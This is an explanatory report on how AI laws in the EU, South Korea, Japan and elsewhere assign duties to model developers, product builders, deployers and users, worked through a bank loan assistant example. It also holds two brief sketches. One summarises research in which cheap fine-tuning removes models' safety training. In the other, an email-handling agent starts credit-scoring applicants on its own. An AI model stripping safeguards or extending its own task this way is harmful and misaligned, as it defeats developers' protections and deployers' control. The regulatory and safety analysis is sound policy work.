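# How National AI Rules Divide Duties Between Model Developers, Deployers and End Users

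## The chain from model to user, and the kinds of rule that apply to it

AI regulation is the body of law and official advice on how companies may build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns who has which duties, because an AI product seldom comes from one company alone. One firm trains a model, others build products on it, organisations deploy those products, and members of the public use them or are affected by their results. Researchers call this sequence the AI supply chain, or value chain. Governments in Europe, Asia and North America have divided the duties along it quite differently.

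Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant that explains loans, asks about income and debts, and suggests how much they could borrow. The bank is the deployer, and the customer typing questions is the end user. The bank bought the assistant from a software firm, the downstream developer. That firm pays another company, the model developer, for access to a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. There may also be an affected person who never uses the assistant, such as a spouse whose income counts towards a joint application.

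### What each party controls and what it knows

The model developer chooses the training data, trains the model and can alter it later, sometimes while the assistant is in use. The software firm writes the assistant's standing instructions and designs the screen that customers see. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, draws much the same boundary, with developers generally handling the technical interface and infrastructure, and firms that build products handling the user's screen and the fit with existing business systems. The bank decides whether to offer the assistant, to which customers, and whether an employee looks at its suggestions before the bank lends. The customer decides what to type and whether to act on the answer.

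Knowledge is distributed differently along the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that model developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how other people will use them. The firms that adapt a model for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. Whoever uses the finished system best understands the task and the consequences of failure, but may never hear of a weakness that someone further up the chain has found. In the loan example, the model developer might know that its model makes more arithmetic mistakes in long conversations, while the bank knows that its mortgage interviews are long. Neither company sees the danger unless somebody puts the two facts together.

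Requiring the developer to tell the bank what it knows solves only part of the problem. A duty to disclose can reach knowledge that companies keep back for commercial reasons, but not risks that nobody has noticed yet. Reed and colleagues add that a company may not realise it has created a risk, and that some risks come from the interaction of several companies' technology and appear only once the system is running.

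The problem is worse with general-purpose models than with older software. A bank that builds an ordinary credit-scoring system can test it on past loans, where it already knows who repaid. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that such a test works because the system has one task, a known range of inputs, and results that a second tester can reproduce. A general-purpose language model learned to predict missing or upcoming words, so there is no single task to test it against, and scores on broad benchmarks are a weak guide to performance in a particular job. A software firm can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on the firm's own data, without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may not know that the fine-tuning happened.

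### Why the division is hard

Accountability works best when one party both knows about a risk and can control it, a condition that Reed and colleagues take from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor. The AI chain separates that knowledge from control. Putting every legal duty on the bank would make it responsible for defects in a model it cannot inspect, while putting every duty on the model developer would make that company responsible for lending decisions it never saw. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party can fairly bear all the responsibility. They would hold the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, and add responsibility further up the chain according to each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm.

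Wang and colleagues are more sceptical of duties at the top of the chain. The uses of a general-purpose model have little in common beyond technical properties such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, and these are poor proxies for harm. South Korea's law uses one such proxy. One of its criteria for extra safety duties is training that takes more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. That count doesn't measure whether a loan assistant treats applicants fairly. Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on uses and their effects, and on all the parties and constraints around each use.

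Their argument is convincing for the loan assistant but less so for dangers present in every product that uses the model. A model that can give real help with a cyberattack is about as dangerous whether a bank or a games company licenses it, and the developer is best placed to find out whether it can give that help. The case for duties on model developers therefore depends on the harm, and a law that covers both unfair lending and cyberattacks has reason to divide the duties in more than one way.

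Control also shifts over time. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the South Korean parliament's research service, has raised the case of a model that worked properly when its developer supplied it but became defective after later training or an update. Jeong wants companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct what happened. Control is also harder to place with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. According to Reed and colleagues, the person using an agent sets the goal and the agent picks the means. A bank that let its assistant file applications and move money might therefore be unable to foresee what the assistant would do, even with every document the developer holds.

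Even a law with duties for several parties can leave a gap between them. At the Seoul seminar where Jeong spoke, in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said the word "provide" in South Korea's AI Basic Act could create such a gap. A lender that screens applications with AI it built itself could argue that it provides loans to its customers but provides AI to nobody. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, by the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), reports Kang's concern that the lender might then not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, which would make the result hard for them to challenge. Kang did not claim that the Act exempts such lenders.

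### Four kinds of rule

Governments and companies have four main ways of dividing responsibility along the chain, and most countries use all of them at once.

Binding law can set duties in advance, so a regulator can act before anyone suffers a loss. Under the EU's transparency rules, for instance, customers who use the loan assistant must be told that they are dealing with AI. Failing to tell them breaks the law even if every customer gets a good loan.

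Official guidance carries no penalty of its own. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry chose it, arguing that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. The pressure on companies is commercial, since the ministries warn that a business may lose opportunities if society finds its precautions inadequate. This pressure is real for a bank with a reputation to protect, but probably weaker for a software firm that customers have never heard of. Guidance can also accompany a binding duty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act.

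Liability applies after harm, when a customer who has lost money seeks compensation. Scattered knowledge is a problem here too. Reed and colleagues observe that responsibility for a human agent's conduct or a machine's failure depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the responsible party took. An unpredictable model makes both harder to establish. Jeong argued that the South Korean Act deals too little with compensation, and that lawmakers still have to connect it to existing damages law and insurance.

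The fourth kind is private contract. The bank and the software firm agree on what the assistant must do, what the firm will disclose and who pays if something goes wrong, and the software firm has a separate agreement with the model developer. These terms can be far more specific than any statute. But they generally bind only the companies that signed them, so the customer and the spouse have no say in them. Even if the bank shifts the cost of a fine to its supplier, the regulator usually still pursues the bank.

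### Where the jurisdictions stand

Advance duties and guidance vary most between countries. As of early December 2026, the main instruments range from statutes with fines to advice that a company may ignore.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Date | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus | In force August 2024; duties start in stages to August 2028 | Yes, with fines |
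| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force 22 January 2026 | Yes; regulator generally defers fines for at least a year |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Fully in force September 2025 | A statute, but without penalties |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | No |
| Singapore | Model governance frameworks for generative AI and for AI agents | May 2024 and January 2026 | No |
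| Hong Kong | Generative AI Technical and Application Guideline | April 2025 | No |
| China | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services; labelling measures | August 2023; September 2025 | Yes |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force 1 March 2026 | Yes |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | November 2025 | No |
| US, federal | Executive Order 14365; National Policy Framework | December 2025; March 2026 | No; the order directs federal agencies |
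| US, states | Separate statutes, such as California's SB 53 | SB 53 in force January 2026 | Yes, each within its own scope |

The last column leaves out some differences of degree. South Korea's Act is binding, but the science ministry is holding back most investigations and fines during a grace period of at least one year. The exceptions, listed in the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, are cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The Act is still changing. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that amendments on public bodies' purchases of AI and support for people whom AI may leave behind took effect on 21 July 2026. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing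 laws before drafting new ones. Amendments may therefore close Kang's gap.

Japan's rules are hard to divide into binding and non-binding. Under Article 7 in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. The Act has no penalty clause. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that the government can still give a company guidance and, where it thinks this necessary, publish the company's name. Two non-binding documents rank below the Act. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) covers government bodies and citizens as well as companies, while the business guidelines cover only those who develop, provide or use AI in business. Both documents therefore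 cover the bank in the example, but only the Headquarters' guideline covers its customer.

Singapore, Hong Kong and India rely on guidance for AI in general and leave binding duties to existing laws on matters such as personal data and consumer protection. Vietnam instead has a single AI statute. China has built its rules piece by piece. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* traces them from measures on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, through the generative AI measures that seven departments drafted together, to the 2025 labelling measures. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, then brought AI into a national statute for the first time.

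The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the federal government and the states disagree about who should write one. Executive Order 14365 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In its March 2026 framework, the White House went further and asked Congress to bar states from regulating model development or holding developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. States would keep their consumer-protection powers. In the loan example, a state could still act against the bank but would have much less power over the model developer. The framework is only a proposal, however, and the Senate had earlier voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to the University of Turku account. State laws such as SB 53, which requires large developers to reduce risks, still apply.

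### The EU timetable after the Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers moved several of the AI Act's dates in July 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Duties for high-risk systems had been due to begin six days later. These are systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or as safety parts of regulated products.

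The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the order that now applies:

- **2 August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models began.
- **2 August 2026:** enforcement of those duties began, and so did the transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content.
- **2 December 2026:** bans began on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. A grace period for marking synthetic content, open to systems already on the market before August, ended.
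- **2 December 2027:** duties begin for high-risk systems in the listed areas.
- **2 August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Model developers thus spent a year under legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes this interval as part of the Act's design. The delay for high-risk systems was unplanned, and the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute it to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities.

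The loan assistant's customers must already be told they are talking to AI, but the stricter duties for systems that assess creditworthiness do not apply until December 2027. Some assistants may escape those duties for longer. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and selling one unit is enough to exempt later sales of the same model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A software firm that sells its assistant to one bank in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to other banks for years without meeting those duties. It would therefore have a reason to launch early and delay any major redesign, even one that made the assistant safer.

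## How a law decides which role a company or person has

The software firm in the loan example can postpone the EU's high-risk duties by leaving its design unchanged, but it has those duties only because it is a provider. A company's role depends mostly on whether it builds, sells, changes or uses an AI system, and little on what the contract calls it.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the two main roles, provider and deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, under which a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has somebody else develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional.

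A company must meet both halves of the provider test. A contractor that writes software to a lender's order and never markets it meets only the development half, and the provider is the lender whose name goes on the software. The supply half includes "putting into service", which covers a company's first use of a system it built for itself. A lender that makes its own screening tool and keeps it in-house is therefore both a provider and a deployer. Kang's worry about South Korea's Act concerned this kind of lender, so the EU definition is tighter on this point.

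The Act's definition of deployer excludes private use, and Article 2(10) also exempts such use from the deployer duties. The customer asking about a mortgage therefore has no role that carries duties. A loan officer who consults the assistant at work uses it professionally but under the bank's authority, so the bank is the deployer. A self-employed mortgage broker who subscribes to an AI tool would be a deployer in their own right.

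### How a deployer becomes a provider

Roles can change after the sale. Article 25 sets out three events that make a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system.

The simplest way to become a provider is to rebrand an existing system. A bank that puts its own name on a high-risk assistant already on the market becomes its provider even if it doesn't change the software, although the parties may allocate the obligations differently by contract. Banks often give their chat assistants a name of their own, so this rule could apply to many that think of themselves only as customers.

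A substantial modification has the same effect if the system is still high-risk afterwards. A conformity assessment is the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements before it goes on the market. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to choose employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be substantial if the vendor had not anticipated them in its assessment.

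The remaining event is a change of purpose that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, which requires no technical change. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a general chat system and connects a recruiting tool to it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company is now the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though the chat system itself is unchanged.

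After any of these events, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider comply. The Digital Omnibus left the three events unchanged and spelled out this help, which now includes telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the original provider does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become high-risk.

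Such a statement may not keep the original provider out of the high-risk rules. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines, published by the Commission in May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final version keeps this rule, a supplier that advertises a general assistant as good at judging loan applications could be a high-risk provider before any bank has adapted it.

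### The one-third test for modified models

Article 25 covers AI systems. A separate test applies to a company that modifies the general-purpose model inside one. The Act gives no criteria for this test, so the European Commission (2025) set them out in guidelines in July 2025. The Commission says the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the amount of arithmetic that training takes, as an indicator of such a change. The company counts as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

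Suppose the loan assistant's model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose somebody fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of past loan conversations and runs through them three times:

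6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.26 × 10²⁰ operations

This is one part in 50,000 of the original training. The modifier would have to do nearly 17,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Both lines have the same number of parameters, so for this kind of fine-tuning, the modifier reaches the threshold when it trains on a third as much data as the original developer did.

Modifiers often cannot do this calculation because the developer has not told them how much compute it used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate that figure either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The model above falls short of 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes the capabilities that bring systemic risk. Unless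 it has been classified as having systemic risk by another route, a modifier who had to use the fixed threshold would face one 63 times lower than the true one. The fine-tuning in the example would still be well below it, but a specialist firm that retrains models heavily could unfairly become a provider merely because the developer kept its compute figure secret.

A company that crosses the line takes on duties only for its modification, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the extra safety duties apply. Few companies will cross the line soon. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet the criterion, which it calls forward-looking, and its *General FAQ* limits the change of role to "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base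 its enforcement on them.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own interface, the compute figure may not show which of the two is modifying it. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's weights, meaning its learned parameters. A company can also become a model's provider without doing any training. This happens when a software firm builds a model into a product for sale in the EU even though the developer has clearly excluded the model from that market.

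A company that modifies a model can sometimes avoid model duties by keeping it in-house. Schnurr explains that a recital to the Act exempts a company's own model from these duties if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a service for outsiders, affects nobody's rights and has no systemic risk. A bank could rely on this exemption for a model that tidies up meeting notes, but hardly for one that helps decide who gets a mortgage.

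### Why South Korea's roles do not match

South Korea's AI Basic Act also regulates two kinds of business. An AI developer develops AI and provides it. An AI-using business operator provides products or services using AI obtained directly or indirectly from a developer. Shin & Kim, a Seoul law firm, translates the second term as "AI deployer", which can mislead readers who know the EU Act. Cooley, an American firm, warns that the Korean definitions "do not correlate" with the EU's provider and deployer, and that an EU provider or deployer could fall into either Korean category.

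The EU and South Korean laws use different criteria to assign roles. EU law distinguishes the company that supplies an AI system from the one that uses it. South Korean law has two kinds of operator, both of them suppliers, and distinguishes them by whether they made the AI or built a service on someone else's. An EU provider that licenses another company's model and sells a finished product is therefore an AI-using business operator in South Korea, and so is an EU deployer that offers the product to its customers.

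The presidential decree and the science ministry's guidelines define these roles in more detail. According to ZwillGen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, "develop" includes modifying a system in a way that significantly affects its performance. A company that outsources development may also be the developer if it has enough control over the design. Internal use for experiments, testing or reference does not make a company an AI-using business operator. One firm can hold both roles, for example by training a model and running a public chatbot on it. The article describes the ministry's guidelines as interpretive and likely to change.

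The Act's third term, user, means whoever receives an AI product or service, and it has also caused confusion. In 2025, before the decree, DIGITIMES gave the example of software that analyses CT and MRI scans. A manufacturer builds the software into a device, a hospital buys the device, a physician reads the result, and the result affects a patient. The law did not make clear which of them was the user. The Act has a separate term, affected person, for someone whose life, safety or basic rights an AI product significantly affects, and the patient fits that description well. The hospital and the physician are harder to classify because they receive one service and provide another.

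### Role lists elsewhere

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business sort companies by activity into AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. A developer builds and trains models and systems, a provider puts them into a product or service, and a business user uses that product or service. A company that does several of these things has several roles. Japan uses "provider" only for the middle role, whereas the EU's term also covers the model developer.

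Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has the longest list of roles: developer, provider, deployer, user and affected person. It has separate roles for building a system and marketing it under one's own name, which the EU combines in one. Hong Kong's guideline on generative AI has technology developers, service providers and service users. It has no separate deployer role, so a bank offering an assistant to the public would most naturally be a service provider. China's generative AI measures have only service providers and users. A company that offers its model through a programming interface is also a service provider.

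Some American states assign duties based on the company instead of the product. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tie their heightened duties to characteristics of the developer, and that in practice these duties fall on large developers. This approach avoids much of the argument about what a system is for, but it leaves out small companies with very capable agents.

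### The parties in the loan example

The table below assumes that the assistant judges creditworthiness, that the software firm sells it under the firm's own name, and that the bank has changed nothing.

| Party | EU | South Korea | Japan's business guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | AI developer | AI developer |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | AI-using business operator; also AI developer if it significantly changes the AI's performance | AI provider |
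| Bank | Deployer | AI-using business operator | AI business user; arguably also AI provider towards its customers |
| Customer | Private user, without deployer duties | User | Outside the guidelines |
| Spouse | Affected person | Affected person | Outside the guidelines |

The bank's role in South Korea is the least certain. It offers the assistant to customers, which makes it an operator, but it also receives the assistant from the software firm, as a user does. If only its own loan officers consulted the assistant, the bank would look much more like a user, and a customer who was refused a loan would be an affected person who never received an AI service.

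The bank's role may change if it fine-tunes the model itself, on the 100 million tokens of loan conversations used above, and the other facts stay the same. In the EU, this training is thousands of times too small to change anyone's role at the level of the model. At the level of the system, the bank's role depends on the software firm's conformity assessment. If the firm planned for fine-tuning by customers in that assessment, and the bank stays within the limits set there, the bank is still only a deployer. If the firm did not plan for it, and the training makes the assistant less accurate for some groups of applicants, the bank has probably made a substantial modification. The bank then becomes the provider of its own version as well as the deployer, and the software firm stops being the provider of that version.

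If the assistant had only explained loan products, it would not have been high-risk, and the same fine-tuning would not have changed anyone's role. The bank would then have become a provider of a high-risk system only if it had also used the assistant to judge applicants.

In South Korea, the bank would keep its existing role and also become an AI developer if the fine-tuning significantly affected performance. Neither the one-third test nor the vendor's conformity assessment affects this outcome. In Japan, the bank would take on the developer's role for the training it does. The software firm keeps its role in both countries, whereas under the EU's system rules a new provider replaces the old one.

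### Should laws regulate downstream developers directly?

The bank's fine-tuning is small and well meant. Another company could use the same budget to train a model to answer requests that the original developer had taught it to refuse, and the one-third test would treat both companies the same way. This is the main problem with leaving downstream developers out of the rules for models.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) collects evidence that small modifications can greatly change a model's safety or capabilities. Researchers have undone a model's safety training at relatively low cost while keeping most of its abilities. One team covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface so that it acted on harmful instructions. Another found that training on harmless datasets could weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Improving capabilities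 is also cheap. Most of the techniques in a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These experiments used older models, but they show why compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

Direct duties on those who modify a model would let a regulator act against a risky modification without waiting for the original developer. Well-meaning companies would also know what to check, and even a simple duty to register would let regulators see who is modifying what.

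One argument against placing duties on firms that modify models is that a regulator could not examine every modified model. Williams and colleagues cite more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and a Microsoft service for adapting OpenAI's models that grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs would burden start-ups most, and many of these firms lack the access or information to find out what their changes have done to a model. Verifiable cases of harm from a modified model were also scarce when Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025, although they suspect that this is partly because the link is hard to prove.

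One alternative is to make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. It might have to test how easily fine-tuning removes its model's safeguards, watch for forbidden training on its own servers, and cut off customers who break its terms. Another alternative is to rely on liability law and voluntary guidance, which requires fewer rules but may do little to make anyone act before harm occurs. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and placing some duties on the original developer. They would impose direct duties on downstream developers only if those developers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level despite these measures, and the duties would meaningfully reduce that risk.

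That order of preference is sensible for models that customers reach through the developer's interface, where the developer can see the training data and withdraw access. It is much weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody upstream can revoke a copy on somebody else's computer. Williams and colleagues want criteria for direct regulation that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to game and don't catch too many companies. The Commission's one-third test avoids catching too many companies, but it tracks risk poorly and is easy to measure only if the original developer discloses its compute.

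The EU's two sets of rules also leave a gap. A firm that removes the refusals from a downloadable model and offers the result as a general chatbot may use far too little compute to count as the model's provider. If the chatbot has no high-risk purpose, Article 25 does not apply either. The firm would still be the provider of an AI system, with duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, but the extra safety duties for models would not apply to it. This is a good argument for direct duties on the few downstream developers who remove safeguards from powerful open models, but not for putting the bank under the same rules.

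### Systems that keep changing

The tests so far assume that someone makes an identifiable change to a finished product, but many AI systems are never finished. Schnurr describes several routine changes to the retailer's recruiting tool: the personnel department periodically retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, the department adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's menu, or the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Each can alter who gets shortlisted, and in each case it is unclear whether the change is a substantial modification.

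The vendor has some control over whether the bank becomes the provider. The Act exempts changes that the provider settled in advance for a system that keeps learning, so a broadly written conformity assessment leaves more room for later updates. Schnurr calls the scope of the assessment a strategic choice because it determines which company must assess the system again. A narrow assessment would be cheaper for the vendor and would make the bank more likely to become the provider by accident.

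Small updates can add up to a different system even if each is harmless. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns against a definition so wide that companies stop improving their products. The views in his paper are his own, but it belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow definition. The periodic check is still a useful idea, because without it a provider could avoid reassessment by splitting a large change into small steps.

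A change to one AI system can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores patients' risk before surgery. Its vendor recalibrates it on newer data under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the system that monitors patients on the ward uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds and was validated on the old scores by its maker, so it may now miss patients who are deteriorating. No vendor has made a substantial modification, and the Act does not make clear who is responsible for the combination of systems.

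### Agents with several suppliers

Article 25 depends on who changed a system's purpose, but with an AI agent, it may be that nobody did. Suppose a bank gives its staff a general-purpose agent and tells it to clear a backlog of customer emails. Some of the emails are loan applications, and the agent starts sorting the applicants by their chance of repaying, although neither the supplier nor the bank has decided to use it for credit scoring. Schnurr considers the change-of-purpose rule ill-suited to such a system, whose purpose in practice emerges from its own behaviour. A milder form of the problem can arise without an agent. Personnel staff might use a general chat assistant to summarise CVs, then gradually start using it to compare candidates. At some point their employer may have become a provider without anyone deciding to change the assistant's purpose.

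Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify the bank's agent as high-risk, but it would not by itself decide whether the supplier or the bank is the provider.

Another problem, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, is that much of what an agent can do comes from tools supplied by companies with no main role under the Act. A lending agent might use one company's service to verify income and another's to check identity. Neither company provides a general-purpose model, and their services may not be AI systems. If the income service returned a wrong figure and the agent turned the applicant down, the software firm would be answerable as provider and the bank as deployer.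 The income-verification company's responsibilities under the Act would depend mainly on its written agreement with the software firm.

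## Duties placed on developers of models and AI products

EU law uses the term "provider" for both the model developer and the software firm in the loan example, but it gives them different duties. The model developer must document its model and, if the model is among the most capable, look for ways it could cause large-scale harm. The software firm must make the assistant accurate and fair enough to judge loan applicants. Most other jurisdictions have rules for products like the assistant but few that bind the model developer.

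### What every model developer must do in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act places four duties on providers of general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluations. It must provide this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. It must also prepare information for firms that build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

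EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the copyright holder has reserved its rights. The developer's policy must therefore include a way to find and respect those reservations, using up-to-date technology. A newspaper that suspects a developer of ignoring its reservation can first check the public summary. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the AI Office's template, but it does not have to list every work.

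Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. This division is sensible because people can learn very little from a model's weights about whose work it was trained on.

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives developers until 2 August 2027 to make models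 released before August 2025 comply.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that level, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk.

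Article 55 then adds four duties, set out in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

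The code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025 provides details missing from Article 55, including which tests to run and how much risk is too much. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of the code's chapters cover the Article 53 duties and the third, on safety and security, covers those in Article 55. Companies can sign individual chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

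The code's safety chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only a harmonised European standard gives a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it. Non-signatories therefore have the same legal duties as signatories but much less detail about how to meet them.

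### How the safety chapter works

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that begins before a model's release. The company writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It then identifies the risks its model could pose, and must always consider four: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, it runs evaluations, works through scenarios, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

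The company next decides whether the risks are acceptable, using tiers it defined in advance. For cyberattacks, one tier might cover models that help a novice use existing hacking tools, and the next might cover models that find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe abilities the model doesn't yet have. The company must also leave a safety margin, since its testers may not have brought out the model's full abilities and users may get around the safeguards. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company cannot proceed. It must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary.

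Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why it decided to go ahead and what would make its reasoning fail. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check how the company interpreted the results. It also describes how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

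The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. Thieves would gain little by stealing an exempt model. Each strong open release may also widen the exemption, reducing the protection that developers must provide for weaker closed models.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a separate commitment requires signatories to assign four functions within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power.

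The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which Article 55 does not. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks is the most demanding part of the chapter, but the company decides what is acceptable. Two developers with equally dangerous models could set their risk tiers differently and reach opposite decisions about release. The AI Office can question either decision. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. How strict the chapter is in practice depends heavily on whether the office has the staff to examine these decisions.

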